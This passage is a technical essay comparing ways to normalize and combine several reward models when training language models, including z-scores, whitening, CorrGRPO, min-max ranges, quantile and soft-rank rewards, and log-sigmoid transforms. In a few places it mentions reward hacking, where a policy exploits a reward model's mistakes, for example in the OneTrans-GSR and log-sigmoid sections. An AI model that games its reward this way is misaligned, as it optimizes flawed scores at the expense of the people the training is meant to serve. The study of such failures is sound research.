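Under the MO-GRPO formula, two rewards always have equal influence because each has the same correlation with the other. With three or more rewards, influence is usually unequal. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an example with three rewards whose standard deviations are 1, 1 and 5. The first two have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and 0.1 with the third. The table shows each reward's influence in this example under four methods, using Ichihara and colleagues' measure.

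| Method | Correlation of rewards 1 and 2 with the advantage | Correlation of reward 3 with the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| Separate z-scores | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Z-scores, then whitening | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| CorrGRPO | 0.43 | 0.94 |

Z-scores stop the third reward from dominating, but the two overlapping rewards now outweigh it. So the claim that MO-GRPO makes all rewards contribute evenly is exactly true only for two rewards, or for more if their correlations happen to balance. Ichihara and colleagues used two rewards in all their language tasks.

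Bai and colleagues chose whitening as the solution for LongCat-Flash, applying it after their compromise between z-scores and ranks. Whitening multiplies the list of normalized rewards by the inverse square root of their covariance matrix, which produces uncorrelated quantities with a variance of 1, and then adds these up. In the example, this narrows the difference but doesn't close it. For two z-scored rewards with correlation ρ, whitening only divides their sum by √(1 + ρ), so their relative weights don't change. Three of the four kinds of task in the LongCat-Flash training run had just two rewards.

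Hu and colleagues proposed a different response to correlation in September 2026. CorrGRPO keeps the raw rewards in the numerator and changes only what GRPO divides by:

A = [(R₁ − mean of R₁) + … + (R_K − mean of R_K)] / (√(sum of all ρᵢⱼ) + ε).

Here ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between rewards i and j within the group, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The sum covers every ordered pair, including each reward paired with itself, which has a correlation of 1. Three uncorrelated rewards give a denominator of √3, and three identical ones give √9 = 3. The more the rewards agree, the smaller the advantage for a given total. If a developer enters the same reward twice and uses no others, the numerator doubles and the denominator rises from 1 to 2, so the duplicate has no effect.

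GRPO also passes that last test, since doubling all the totals doubles their standard deviation. Hu and colleagues wanted to fix a subtler problem. GRPO's denominator does depend on correlations, but mainly on those that involve widely spread rewards. In the example, the third reward's variance makes up 25 of the 30.8 units under the square root. CorrGRPO's denominator depends only on the correlations.

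This does not give the rewards equal influence, as the last row of the table shows. Within a group, CorrGRPO's advantages are GRPO's multiplied by one positive number, so the responses keep their order and relative distances. The multiplier changes only how much each prompt influences training relative to other prompts. Hu and colleagues state that rescaling a reward leaves their denominator unchanged but still changes the advantage. They see this as desirable because it preserves the weights that the developer built into the rewards. Their coding reward, for instance, gives 0.60 for passing all the tests and 0.05 for correct formatting, and z-scoring those weighted components would remove the difference. CorrGRPO therefore suits developers who trust their reward scales, but it doesn't help a developer who has downloaded two reward models with unknown units.

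Whether overlap between rewards needs correcting depends on what the rewards represent. If two reward models both measure politeness, politeness probably shouldn't count twice. But if each reward model represents a person, discounting two people because they agree takes away part of their vote. Bai and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both use rewards for qualities such as correctness and length, so this problem does not arise in their work.

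### When rewards should not have equal influence

Ichihara and colleagues themselves write that equal influence is reasonable when the objectives are meant to be equally important and the main danger is a mismatch of scale. They add that it can be a mistake when the objectives have different priorities, such as safety and style. A developer who z-scores those two and adds them without weights has decided that a typical difference in style matters as much as a typical difference in safety.

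The other exception Ichihara and colleagues name is reward models that differ in reliability. A standard deviation reflects both real differences in quality and the reward model's errors. If eight responses are equally harmless and a harmlessness model scores them slightly differently by mistake, z-scoring stretches those errors to the same spread as real differences in helpfulness. Ichihara and colleagues suggest multiplying each z-score by a weight that reflects the objective's priority or the developer's confidence in the reward model, but they leave how to set those weights to future work.

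## The case for giving every reward equal range (min-max)

Min-max normalization gives every reward the same range from its worst result to its best, rather than the same spread. If each reward model represents a person, moving from that person's worst attainable result to their best counts the same for everyone. Aziz describes the underlying concern that the amount of utility a person gets matters less than what fraction it is of the most they could have had.

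Min-max differs most clearly from z-scores on pass-or-fail rewards. Z-scores widen the gap between passing and failing as success becomes rare, while min-max always sets it to 1.

Aziz adds a guarantee that holds even for people who reject the common scale. If a policy reaches 90% of the highest possible total of min-max scores, no other policy can raise everyone's gain over their own worst result by more than a ninth, because its total would exceed the maximum. Doubling one person's raw scores doubles their gain under every policy, so the guarantee holds in any units. But the same reasoning works on any scale without negative scores, so it doesn't favor min-max over the others.

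Min-max stops people from gaining influence by inflating all their scores, but they can still gain it by exaggerating selectively. In the six-response example, b beat a by 1.60 to 1.55 under min-max. If the person behind A had scored b at 10 instead of 12, A's range would still have been 0 to 20, but a would have won by 1.55 to 1.50.

### The range over responses and the range over policies

"Best and worst attainable result" can refer to the scores of single responses or to the expected reward of whole policies. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, use policies. Write Jᵢ(π) for person i's expected reward under policy π. Their normalized reward is

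(rᵢ − lowest Jᵢ) / (highest Jᵢ − lowest Jᵢ),

where the lowest and highest values are taken over all policies. Everyone's expected reward then runs from 0 under their worst policy to 1 under their best. They leave out anyone who is indifferent between all policies, for whom the formula would divide by zero. The voting rules they favor need only each person's ranking of policies, which the formula doesn't change, so for them it is mostly a convenience. For a developer who adds rewards, it determines how much each one counts.

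Their setting allows long sequences of decisions, in which one action affects the next situation. A chatbot that gives a single answer to each prompt is a simpler case. Its expected reward is an average over prompts, and it can choose its answer to each prompt independently. Person i's best policy therefore gives the highest-scoring response to every prompt, and the worst policy gives the lowest-scoring one. Subtracting the two averages gives

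policy-level range = average over prompts x of [highest rᵢ(x, y) − lowest rᵢ(x, y)],

where the highest and lowest scores are over all responses y to that prompt.

The arbitrary offset C(x) cancels inside the brackets, but not if a developer takes the highest and lowest scores over all prompts together. Suppose half the prompts ask for soup recipes and half ask about medication, and a helpfulness model's scores run from 100 to 104 on the first kind and from 0 to 6 on the second. The range over all responses is 104, nearly all of it due to the offset, while the policy-level range is 5. *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF* (2025) reports that ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models do distribute their scores unevenly across domains, and it treats absolute scores from different domains as generally incomparable.

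Applying min-max within each prompt also removes the offset, but it gives every prompt equal weight under every reward. The policy-level range avoids this. Suppose a harmlessness model's scores differ by at most 0.2 on a prompt about soup and by at most 9.8 on a prompt about medication, so the average range is also 5. The table shows the gap between the best and worst response.

| Prompt | Reward | Raw gap | Min-max within the prompt | Policy-level range |
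|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | Helpfulness | 4 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Soup | Harmlessness | 0.2 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Medication | Helpfulness | 6 | 1 | 1.20 |
| Medication | Harmlessness | 9.8 | 1 | 1.96 |

With the policy-level range, harmlessness hardly matters for soup and outweighs helpfulness for medication, although both rewards have the same range overall.

### Estimating the best and worst

A developer has to estimate both ends of each reward's range. One way to estimate the top is to sample many responses to each prompt, keep the highest score for each, and average those scores over prompts. Another is to train a policy on that reward alone and measure its average score.

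Both estimates tend to fall below the reward model's true maximum. Sampling misses responses that the language model rarely writes. Training can end before it reaches the maximum, and the KL penalty deliberately limits how far it moves the policy. The choice of β can also change which reward seems easiest to satisfy. For *MPO*, Wang and colleagues trained separate policies for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, and had GPT models compare their answers with the starting model's. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the humor policy's win rate on humor from 56.5% to 62.2%, but lowered the harmlessness policy's win rate on harmlessness from 61.2% to 54.3%.

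The top of the range can also be too high, because the best-scoring responses may exploit the reward model's mistakes. The recommender *OneTrans-GSR* may be an example. ByteDance trained one version on a single reward model and another on the average of three, minus a small penalty for disagreement among them. The single-model version gained more on the reward model's sales score (33.7% against 28.7%) but raised actual sales per user by less (1.41% against 2.63%). Exploited mistakes would explain the reversal, but the two measures differ enough that other explanations are possible.

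These errors reduce the influence of reward models that are easy to exploit, because their ranges are inflated, and increase the influence of rewards that are hard to optimize, because their ranges are short.

The minimum reward is harder to estimate than the maximum. A developer can take the lowest score in a set of samples or train a policy to make the score as low as possible. Ordinary samples seldom include terrible responses, so the lowest score among them overestimates the minimum. A policy trained to minimize the score is likely to produce gibberish or abuse unlike anything in the reward model's training comparisons, so the model's scores for these outputs are unreliable.

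*Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback* (Zhong, Deng and colleagues, 2024) bounds how far a policy learned from limited comparisons can fall short of the best one. The bound grows when the data contain less information about the relevant responses. These are only the best policy's responses if the rewards are simply added, but they also include each person's worst responses if the method subtracts each person's lowest score. The paper suggests using the reward of a reference policy as the zero instead. Dividing by the distance from there to the highest reward would give equal weight to each person's possible gain over the reference policy, which is a different notion of equality from the one in the theorems about range normalization.

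### Why protecting the worst-off needs a common zero

Some developers maximize the lowest reward instead of a sum. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) describes MaxMin-RLHF as learning a reward model for each group of people and training the policy to raise the expected reward of the group with the lowest.

An arbitrary offset in one reward cancels when rewards are added, but it can change which reward is lowest. Wang and colleagues point out that if one reward model scores every response lower than the others, the policy depends largely on that model. Two of the open reward models compared earlier had means 47 points apart and standard deviations of about 3. On answers like those, a policy trained on the lower of the two scores would learn almost entirely from the lower-scoring model, no matter how satisfied the people whose preferences it represents were.

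The worst-off rule also depends on the unit. Aziz notes that it favors whoever has the most scaled-down utilities, since small numbers tend to be the lowest. The minimum therefore needs both a common unit and a common zero, while a sum needs only a common unit. Zhong and colleagues show that the product of utilities needs a zero for each person but no common unit, because doubling one person's utilities doubles every product without changing their order.

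Their own remedy for the zero is to subtract each person's lowest score on the prompt. For the worst-off rule, the policy then maximizes

average over prompts of the smallest, across people m, of [rₘ(x, y) − lowest rₘ(x, ·)],

where y is the policy's response. *MPO* instead subtracts a baseline computed from the reference policy π₀:

normalized r(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log(average over y′ from π₀ of exp(r(x, y′)/β)).

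The baseline lies between the average and the highest score of the reference policy's responses, and moves toward the highest as β shrinks. It equals the best result that training on r alone could achieve for that prompt, after subtracting the KL penalty. Zhong and colleagues set everyone's zero at their worst result, whereas *MPO* sets it at this baseline. Under the worst-off rule, *MPO* therefore favors whoever falls furthest short of what training for them alone would achieve.

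Wang and colleagues prove that after this step, no reward's range can lie entirely below another's. If r is the normalized reward, exp(r/β) averages 1 over the reference policy, so every reward is at least zero for some response and at most zero for some response. They describe the result as a shared scale, but overlapping ranges can still differ greatly in width.

Suppose only two responses are possible, and the reference policy produces them equally often. Reward 1 scores them 1 and 0, reward 2 scores them 0 and 10, and β is 1. The last column shows how often a policy would produce the first response if it maximized the lower of the two expected rewards, minus the KL penalty.

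| Normalization | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the minimum | 1 and 0 | 0 and 10 | 73% |
| MPO's baseline | 0.38 and −0.62 | −9.31 and 0.69 | 12% |
| Min-max | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 50% |

Subtracting the minimum favors the narrow reward, which is usually the lower one because it can never rise above 1, while MPO's baseline favors the wide reward because it can fall further from its best result. Min-max scaling treats the two alike because it fixes both the zero and the unit.

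Min-max normalization also guarantees that, with M people and no KL penalty, maximizing the lowest normalized reward gives everyone at least 1/M of their range. A policy could reach that level by picking one person at random for each prompt and writing that person's favorite response, so the policy that maximizes the lowest reward must give everyone at least as much. Zhong and colleagues cite a similar guarantee for maximizing the product, under a convexity assumption. Maximizing the sum can leave one person at zero.

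No normalization makes up for a poor reward model. *SharedRep-RLHF* reports that MaxMin-RLHF's results for a minority get worse as that minority's share of the data shrinks. Taking the minimum also discards information about every other group, and *APPA* (2026) warns that learning can stall once the worst-off group has improved. It proposes adjustable weights for all groups instead, with a plain average once their rewards are nearly identical. But judging whether two groups' rewards are nearly identical also assumes that they share a zero and a unit.

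### Multiplying min-max scores in a group

For each shopper's request, *OneTrans-GSR*, published in November 2026, generates 32 lists of products, videos, livestreams and advertisements. Reward models score each list for clicks, orders, sales and repeat purchases. The method rescales each objective to run from 0 to 1 over the 32 lists, raises any score below 0.0001 to that floor, and combines them in a weighted geometric mean:

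reward = s₁^w₁ · s₂^w₂ · s₃^w₃ · s₄^w₄,

where the s are the floored scores and the weights w add up to 1. It then z-scores the result within the group before training.

Because the scores are multiplied, a low score on any objective greatly reduces the combined score. With equal weights, a list that is worst on clicks and best on everything else gets 0.1, while a list halfway up on all four gets 0.5. Averaging would give them 0.75 and 0.5, reversing their order. Without the floor, the first list would get 0 regardless of its other scores.

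The drawback is that min-max within a group always gives the lowest score the floor value, even when all 32 click scores are nearly the same. With equal weights, the list with that score gets a tenth of the reward it would have had with the top click score. A trivial difference can thus become a large penalty, and multiplying the scores makes this worse.

The developers compared their method with GDPO, which adds z-scores, using the same reward models for both. Their method had larger average score gains for orders (31% against 25%) and sales (29% against 11%), but a smaller gain for clicks (8% against 15%). The evaluation covered only three days, with large daily variation, and the methods differ in how they combine scores as well as how they normalize them.

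### When one response sets the scale

The main objection to min-max is that a single extreme score can determine the whole scale. Suppose seven responses have scores ranging from 4 to 6, and an eighth is mistakenly scored −14. The range grows from 2 to 20, so a one-point gap between two good responses normalizes to 0.05 instead of 0.5, and this reward loses nine-tenths of its influence on the choice between them.

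The policy-level range is much less sensitive to isolated errors because it averages over prompts. If the gap is 5 on 999 prompts and 105 on one, the average is 5.1. Averaging doesn't help if every prompt has some absurd response with an extremely low score. A developer then has to decide which responses are realistic enough to count.

Another remedy is to clip scores to fixed bounds before computing the range. But developers have to choose those bounds separately for each reward model, in the units that normalization is supposed to make irrelevant. They can avoid this by using percentiles, for example by setting the 5th percentile of the scores to 0 and the 95th to 1, so that a few extreme responses no longer affect the scale. This requires a fairly large sample, since the 5th percentile of eight scores is close to the minimum. It also weakens the argument for min-max, because percentiles,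 like the standard deviation, depend on how common each response is.

Extreme scores are sometimes the ones that matter most. Suppose a harmlessness model scores 99 answers evenly between 4 and 5 and one dangerous answer at −15. Min-max gives the dangerous answer 0 and the others between 0.95 and 1, so the reward separates the dangerous answer sharply from the safe ones but barely distinguishes among the safe ones. With percentile endpoints, the dangerous answer gets about −21, and trivial differences among the safe answers spread over the whole range from 0 to 1. If the developer then clips the results to that range, the dangerous answer gets the same score as the least harmless of the safe ones.

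## The case for ranks and win probabilities

Min-max scaling and z-scores both assume that the gaps between a reward model's scores are meaningful. Supporters of ranks doubt this because annotators choose between two responses and never report a score. Each choice shows which response wins, and repeated choices show how often. Supporters therefore argue that developers should use the probability of winning as the scale. It runs from 0 to 1 for every reward, and a 70% chance of winning means the same thing for a helpfulness model as for a harmlessness model.

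*Preference learning made easy* (2025) gives a formal version of this argument. It proves that if a measure of a policy's quality must respect both people's preferences and how often the policy writes each response, only win rates against some chosen set of opponents qualify. Developers can transform the probabilities before averaging them and still meet these requirements, so plain win probabilities are not the only option. Average raw reward also qualifies if the Bradley–Terry model holds, because the difference between two scores is then the log-odds of winning.

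If the Bradley–Terry model fails, score differences no longer give the probability that people prefer one response to another, but a win rate is still the fraction of comparisons a response wins. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. No set of Bradley–Terry scores reproduces these percentages, but each response still has a well-defined average win rate of 50% against the other two.

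### Ranking every possible policy

Alamdari and colleagues avoid score gaps by ranking whole policies. Each person orders all possible policies by the expected reward they would get. Since a policy can mix responses in any proportions, there are infinitely many policies, and a voting rule can't count how many lie below a given one. Alamdari and colleagues measure their volume instead. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are the frequencies with which it takes each action in each situation. For a chatbot with one prompt and three possible responses, these points fill a triangle with one response at each corner. Larger problems produce flat-sided solids in more dimensions. Person i's rank for policy π is

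Fᵢ(π) = (volume of the policies that person i likes no better than π) / (volume of all policies).

This is the chance that π is at least as good for person i as a policy drawn uniformly at random.

The Borda rule picks the policy with the highest total of Fᵢ over all people. The maximum-quantile rule picks the policy whose lowest Fᵢ is as high as possible. The two are related because if a policy's Fᵢ is at least q for everyone, its Borda total is at least q times the highest possible total, since no Fᵢ can exceed 1.

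The maximum-quantile rule guarantees everyone a rank of at least 1/e, about 37%, because some policy always reaches that rank for all of them, no matter how many people there are or what they want. The proof uses the policy at the solid's center of gravity. A person's expected reward is a weighted sum of a policy's coordinates, so the policies they like exactly as much as the central one lie on a flat cut through the center. Branko Grünbaum proved in 1960 that any such cut leaves at least 1/e of a convex body's volume on each side. The policies the person likes less are all on one side, so the central policy ranks above at least 1/e of the alternatives for that person and, by the same argument, for everyone else.

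No better guarantee is possible in general, but the example Alamdari and colleagues give to show this needs to be reversed. Their example has as many people as responses, and each person has a different favorite. When there are many responses, a policy that picks among them uniformly at random has a rank of about 63% for everyone, well above the guarantee. The example works if each person instead objects to a different response and is indifferent among the others. The uniform policy's rank is then close to 37% for everyone, and any other policy has a lower rank for at least one person.

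Even the unreversed example shows that a policy can rank respectably for a person while being nearly worthless to them. With 100 people and 100 favorite responses, the uniform policy gives each person only 1% of their min-max range, but it outranks 63% of all policies for every person, because most other policies rarely produce that person's favorite either.

The central policy ignores everyone's preferences and serves only to establish the guarantee. To find a better policy, Alamdari and colleagues guess a value of q, calculate the expected reward each person needs to reach that rank, and use linear programming to check whether any policy gives everyone that much. They then raise or lower q and repeat. When several policies tie, they suggest choosing the one with the highest sum of expected rewards, though this requires a common scale.

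This approach does not work for chatbots. If a chatbot gives one answer per prompt, the central policy writes every possible text with equal probability, so it writes gibberish. Random policies also have nearly equal expected rewards when there are many possible responses. With a million possible responses whose scores have a standard deviation of 1, the expected rewards of random policies have a standard deviation of only 0.001. Almost any policy that writes sensible text would therefore rank near 100% for everyone, and the ranks could not help a developer choose among sensible policies. Ranks are also hard to compute. Alamdari and colleagues sampled 500,000 random policies to estimate ranks in a simulation with 243 states and six actions, and they write that problems with more than thousands of states or actions need better algorithms.

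### Quantiles as training rewards

Developers of language models rank single responses instead, comparing them with what an actual model writes. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, replace a response's score with

C(x, y) = chance that y outscores a response drawn from the reference policy, with ties counting as half.

This is quantile normalization with the reference policy's responses as the reference sample. If ties are negligible, the new scores of those responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt and every reward model.

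Training on C also has a clear purpose, because the average of C over a new policy's responses is that policy's win rate against the reference policy, as judged by the reward model. Maximizing this average minus the KL penalty therefore gives the best trade-off between winning more often and staying close to the reference policy.

Developers have to estimate C from a sample, and Balashankar and colleagues use 100 reference responses per prompt. Their error bound implies that, with 95% probability, all the estimated quantiles for a prompt are within 0.14 of their true values. They also plotted raw scores from a helpfulness reward model against ranks for ten prompts. For most prompts the points were far from a straight line, and the shape varied between prompts, so a one-point gap in raw score can separate many reference responses on one prompt and few on another.

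Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, exploit the even spread to simplify training itself. The exact solution of the standard objective, for a single reward R, can be rearranged as

β · log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) = R(x, y) − β · log Z(x),

where Z(x) is the average of exp(R/β) over the reference policy's responses. If Z were known, training would be ordinary regression: take a response, compute the right-hand side, and adjust the policy until the left-hand side matches. But rare, very high rewards dominate the average. For rewards that follow a standard bell curve, with β at 0.1, Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. Direct preference optimization avoids the problem by training on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where Z cancels.

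Quantile rewards make Z a known constant. Since they are spread evenly between 0 and 1,

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β(exp(1/β) − 1).

With β at 0.1, Z is about 2,203. Training to the optimum would make the reference policy's best response ten times as likely, leave a response at the 77th percentile about as likely, and make the median response about a fifteenth as likely. These factors are the same for any prompt and any reward model, so a given β always produces the same amount of change from the reference policy at the optimum. With raw scores, the right β depends on the units of the reward model's scores.

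Matrenok and colleagues used between 1 and 20 reference responses per prompt. On one of their two chat datasets, a single reference response was enough for their best results. With one reference, the quantile is 1 if the training response scores at least as high as the reference and 0 otherwise. On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward was the share of tests passed, their method raised the average pass rate from 20.9% to 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for direct preference optimization.

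These experiments show that a model can learn well from ranks, but they used one reward at a time. Balashankar and colleagues also trained for helpfulness and harmlessness separately. With several rewards, the constant Z no longer applies, because a sum of quantiles isn't uniformly distributed even when each quantile is. A developer could restore the uniform distribution by ranking the sums.

*InfAlign* shows that plain quantiles are not the best training reward when users generate several answers and keep the best, or when attackers generate several and keep the most harmful. For the best of four answers, exp(10C) does better, where C is the quantile, and 63% of its range lies in the top tenth of the ranks. For the worst of four, −exp(−10C) does better, and 63% of its range lies in the bottom tenth. A developer might sensibly want the first reward for helpfulness and the second for harmlessness,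 but the first spans about 22,000 points and the second about 1, so adding them would require a new decision about scale.

### From hard ranks to win probabilities

A hard rank counts a win by a hair as a full win. Soft ranks give partial credit. Poddar and colleagues needed a common scale because their reward model, which adapts to each user's tastes, produced scores on vastly different scales for different users. They replaced each score with the average probability of beating a set of sampled alternatives z:

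soft rank of y = average over z of σ(r(x, y) − r(x, z)).

Here r is the reward model's score for that user. Suppose a response scores 2 and the alternatives score 0, 1 and 4. The Bradley–Terry model gives the response probabilities of 0.88, 0.73 and 0.12 of beating them, so its soft rank is the mean, 0.58. Its hard rank is 0.67, because it beats two of the three.

Soft ranks approach hard ranks as choices become less noisy. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a more consistent annotator has wider score gaps, which we can represent by multiplying every gap by τ. As τ grows, σ(τ · gap) approaches 1 for positive gaps and 0 for negative ones, and stays at one half for ties. The soft rank is the average of these values, so it approaches the share of alternatives that the response beats. In the example, it is 0.51 at τ = 0.1, 0.63 at τ = 2 and 0.67 at τ = 10.

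Lee and colleagues make τ an explicit setting in their formula. They train one model to follow whatever objective weights a user writes into the prompt, and they use soft ranks to find the weights on which it currently performs worst, so that they can train it on those. Changing τ, or switching to min-max, had little effect on the resulting trade-offs. This is weak evidence about using ranks as rewards, though, because they train the model on a weighted sum of raw scores.

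Soft ranks have an advantage over hard ranks when a reward model gives responses similar scores, because soft ranks keep the difference small. The earlier harmlessness model's scores differ by 0.2 points on the soup prompt and 9.8 on the medication prompt. If each prompt has only two responses, and both are in the reference sample, their soft ranks differ by 0.05 for soup and 0.50 for medication, whereas hard ranks would treat the two gaps alike.

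The difference in soft ranks has a ceiling, however. If a helpfulness model scores the medication answers 6 points apart in the opposite direction, its soft ranks also differ by 0.50, to two decimal places. Harmlessness therefore loses the extra weight that its larger gap would have given it.

### Beating a reference response on every count

When win probabilities are added, a good result on one reward can make up for a poor result on another. To limit this, Wang and colleagues propose a log-sigmoid transformation in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They define a response as good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. They then ask which reward would train a policy to match the reference policy's distribution, conditioned on the response being good.

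By Bayes' rule, that target gives each response a probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) · P(good | x, y).

The standard objective, with β equal to 1, leads to probabilities proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(reward). The two match if the reward is log P(good | x, y). (Other values of β raise P(good) to the power 1/β.) Under the Bradley–Terry model, P(good) is the logistic function of the gap between the response and the reference response, so the reward should be

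u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)),

where r_ref(x) is the score of the reference response.

With several rewards, the target becomes a response that is good on every count. Suppose that, once the prompt and the response are fixed, the judgment on each quality is independent of the judgments on the others. The probability of being good on all of them is then the product

σ(r₁ − r₁,ref) · σ(r₂ − r₂,ref) · … · σ(rₙ − rₙ,ref),

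and its logarithm is u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ. So adding the transformed rewards trains the policy toward responses that pass every test at once.

The table compares this with two other ways of adding. The first two rows are Wang and colleagues' own example.

| Chance of beating the reference on A and on B | Sum of raw gaps | Sum of win probabilities | Chance of being good on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 90% | 4.4 | 1.80 | 81% |
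| 45% and 99% | 4.4 | 1.44 | 45% |
| 50% and 50% | 0.0 | 1.00 | 25% |
| 5% and 99% | 1.7 | 1.04 | 5% |

Raw scores rate the first two responses equally, whereas the other two methods rate the balanced one higher. In the last two rows, even the sum of win probabilities is slightly higher for the response that almost certainly fails on A, and only the product is clearly lower for it.

The slope of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), which falls as a response improves. It is 0.98 when the response is 4 points below the reference, 0.50 when they are level, and 0.02 when it is 4 points above. The transformed reward rises almost as fast as the raw score when the response is far below the reference, and barely rises when it is far above. In the earlier example of two responses that beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time, training on raw scores multiplied the odds of the second by ten, while training on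 transformed scores multiplies them by 1.01. The transformation also weakens the incentive to reach extremely high scores, which are often the reward model's mistakes, and Wang and colleagues found less reward hacking in their experiments.

Subtracting the reference score is essential because each prompt's arbitrary offset would otherwise determine whether the responses fell on the steep or the flat part of the curve. The score of any response to the same prompt would remove the offset, but the choice of reference determines the standard for the other responses. For harmlessness alone, Wang and colleagues used variations on "I can't answer that" as references. For helpfulness alone, they used an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt.

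These reference scores replace objective weights. Wang and colleagues add the transformed rewards without weights, since they see no clear interpretation for a weighted sum. To emphasize helpfulness, a developer raises its reference score, so that responses stay on the steep part of the curve for longer. A reference score is easier to explain to an outsider than a weight of 0.6 because it describes how good an answer has to be. But the developer is still choosing how much each reward counts, and comparisons don't determine that choice.

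The formula also assumes that the reward models are independent. If two of them both measure politeness and always agree, a response with a 50% chance of being good on one has a 50% chance of being good on both. The formula gives 25%, so politeness counts twice, as it does when a developer adds z-scores.

### Lost gaps and the Bradley–Terry unit

Hard ranks do worst when a few responses are much worse than the rest. In the earlier harmlessness example, the model gives 99 safe answers scores spaced evenly between 4 and 5, and gives one dangerous answer −15. The last column below uses 4.5 as the reference score.

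| Answer | Raw score | Hard rank | Soft rank | Log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | −15 | 0.00 | 0.01 | −19.5 |
| Least harmless safe answer | 4 | 0.01 | 0.39 | −1.0 |
| Most harmless safe answer | 5 | 0.99 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

With hard ranks, the step from dangerous to safe is worth 0.01, while trivial differences among the safe answers are worth up to 0.98. If the developer adds a helpfulness reward on the same scale, a dangerous answer can get a higher total than the safe answer ranked lowest on harmlessness by beating only a couple more alternatives on helpfulness than that answer does. With soft ranks, the step from dangerous to safe is larger than the differences among safe answers, and with the log-sigmoid transformation it is far larger.

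Bai and colleagues had the same aim when they compressed the score gaps for LongCat-Flash. Each gap between neighboring scores becomes

log(1 + gap/(b · IQR)),

where b sets the strength of the compression and IQR is the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of that reward's scores across the batch. Something has to define what counts as a large gap, and here it is another measure of spread.

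Soft ranks and the log-sigmoid transformation use the Bradley–Terry model to interpret gaps between scores. A gap of 1 means the higher-scoring answer has a 73% chance of winning. The safe answers' scores differ by at most 1, so their soft ranks stay close together. If the reward model's scores were ten times as large, the soft ranks would nearly match the hard ranks.

Rescaling a reward model can also change which response wins when soft ranks are added. Suppose model A prefers the first of two responses by 1.5 points, a win probability of 82%, and model B prefers the second by 2 points, a win probability of 88%. The second response has the higher total. If longer training then doubles A's gap to 3 points, A's win probability for the first response rises to 95%, and that response wins instead. The two responses tie under hard ranks in both cases.

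Poddar and colleagues hold that comparisons carry no information about the scale of rewards, but that the resulting win probabilities are properly scaled. These claims are in tension because each probability is a function of a score gap, so if the gaps have the wrong unit, the probabilities are wrong too. Soft ranks do limit the resulting error. Doubling a gap of 4 moves the probability only from 98% to 99.97%, but doubling a gap of 0.2 moves it from 55% to 60%, which nearly doubles that reward's influence. The log-sigmoid transformation has no such limit for poor responses. If a response is 4 points below the reference, doubling the gap doubles the penalty from about 4 to about 8.

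Developers can check the Bradley–Terry unit against people's choices, unlike a z-score's unit. Suppose a reward model predicts a 90% preference on a set of new comparisons, but annotators choose the predicted winner only 75% of the time. The odds should be 3 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. Score gaps are log-odds, so these gaps are twice as wide as they should be, and halving all the scores would correct them. If a developer did this for every reward model, a given score gap would correspond to the same preference odds in each, even if the models had trained for different lengths of time.

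That unit measures how consistently an annotator chooses, so a more consistent annotator still counts for more. In the example, one annotator prefers the short answer 73% of the time and the other prefers the long one 99% of the time. The soft ranks of the two answers differ by 0.23 for the first annotator and 0.49 for the second, a ratio of about 2, compared with 4.6 for raw scores. Hard ranks would make the two annotators equal. None of these scales distinguishes an answer that people almost always prefer because it has one fewer typo from one they almost always prefer because following it won't poison them.

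## The case for leaving the scale to the weights, or doing without one

Z-scores, min-max scaling and win probabilities all set how much one point of each reward counts. Some developers see no need to decide this in advance. If a scale stays fixed during training, choosing it has the same effect as choosing objective weights, so developers can skip the scale and pick weights by looking at the resulting policies. Other developers combine rewards without comparing points on one reward with points on another.

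### Fixed normalization as a choice of weights

Suppose a developer subtracts a fixed number from each reward rᵢ, divides by a fixed number sᵢ and multiplies by the weight wᵢ. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) · exp([w₁r₁(x, y)/s₁ + … + wₙrₙ(x, y)/sₙ]/β).

The subtracted numbers cancel, as offsets always do in a weighted sum. Each sᵢ appears only in the ratio wᵢ/sᵢ, so dividing a reward by 5 has the same effect as dividing its weight by 5.

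If the weights have to add up to 1, rescaling β can compensate. Let S be the sum of all the wᵢ/sᵢ. Raw rewards with weights of (wᵢ/sᵢ)/S and a KL penalty of β/S lead to the same policy as z-scored rewards with weights of wᵢ and a KL penalty of β. For example, suppose two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, and they are z-scored and weighted equally, with β at 0.1. Raw rewards with weights of 0.83 and 0.17 and β at 0.17 give the same result.

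By varying the weights and β, a developer can therefore reach the same set of policies on every fixed scale. The scale determines only which of these policies equal weights produce. In the six-response example, switching from min-max to z-scores changed the winner from b to a. Keeping min-max and changing the weights from 0.50 each to 0.54 and 0.46 would have done the same.

Two methods with the same optimum can still train differently. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that repeatedly replacing the reference policy with the newly trained one has the same optimum as lowering β, but it produced a much higher true reward in experiments. Rescaling is less likely to cause such a difference, because the objectives are identical up to a constant factor.

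Normalization can still make good weights easier to find. If one reward has 100 times the spread of another, a developer who tries weights in steps of 0.1 will never give the narrow reward even a tenth of the other's influence. Equal influence requires a weight of 0.99 on the narrow reward.

### Where the equivalence breaks

The argument fails if the divisor changes from prompt to prompt. In the earlier soup and medication example, min-max scaling within each prompt makes a point of harmlessness worth 20 points of helpfulness for soup but only 0.6 for medication, and no single pair of weights on the raw scores can produce both ratios.

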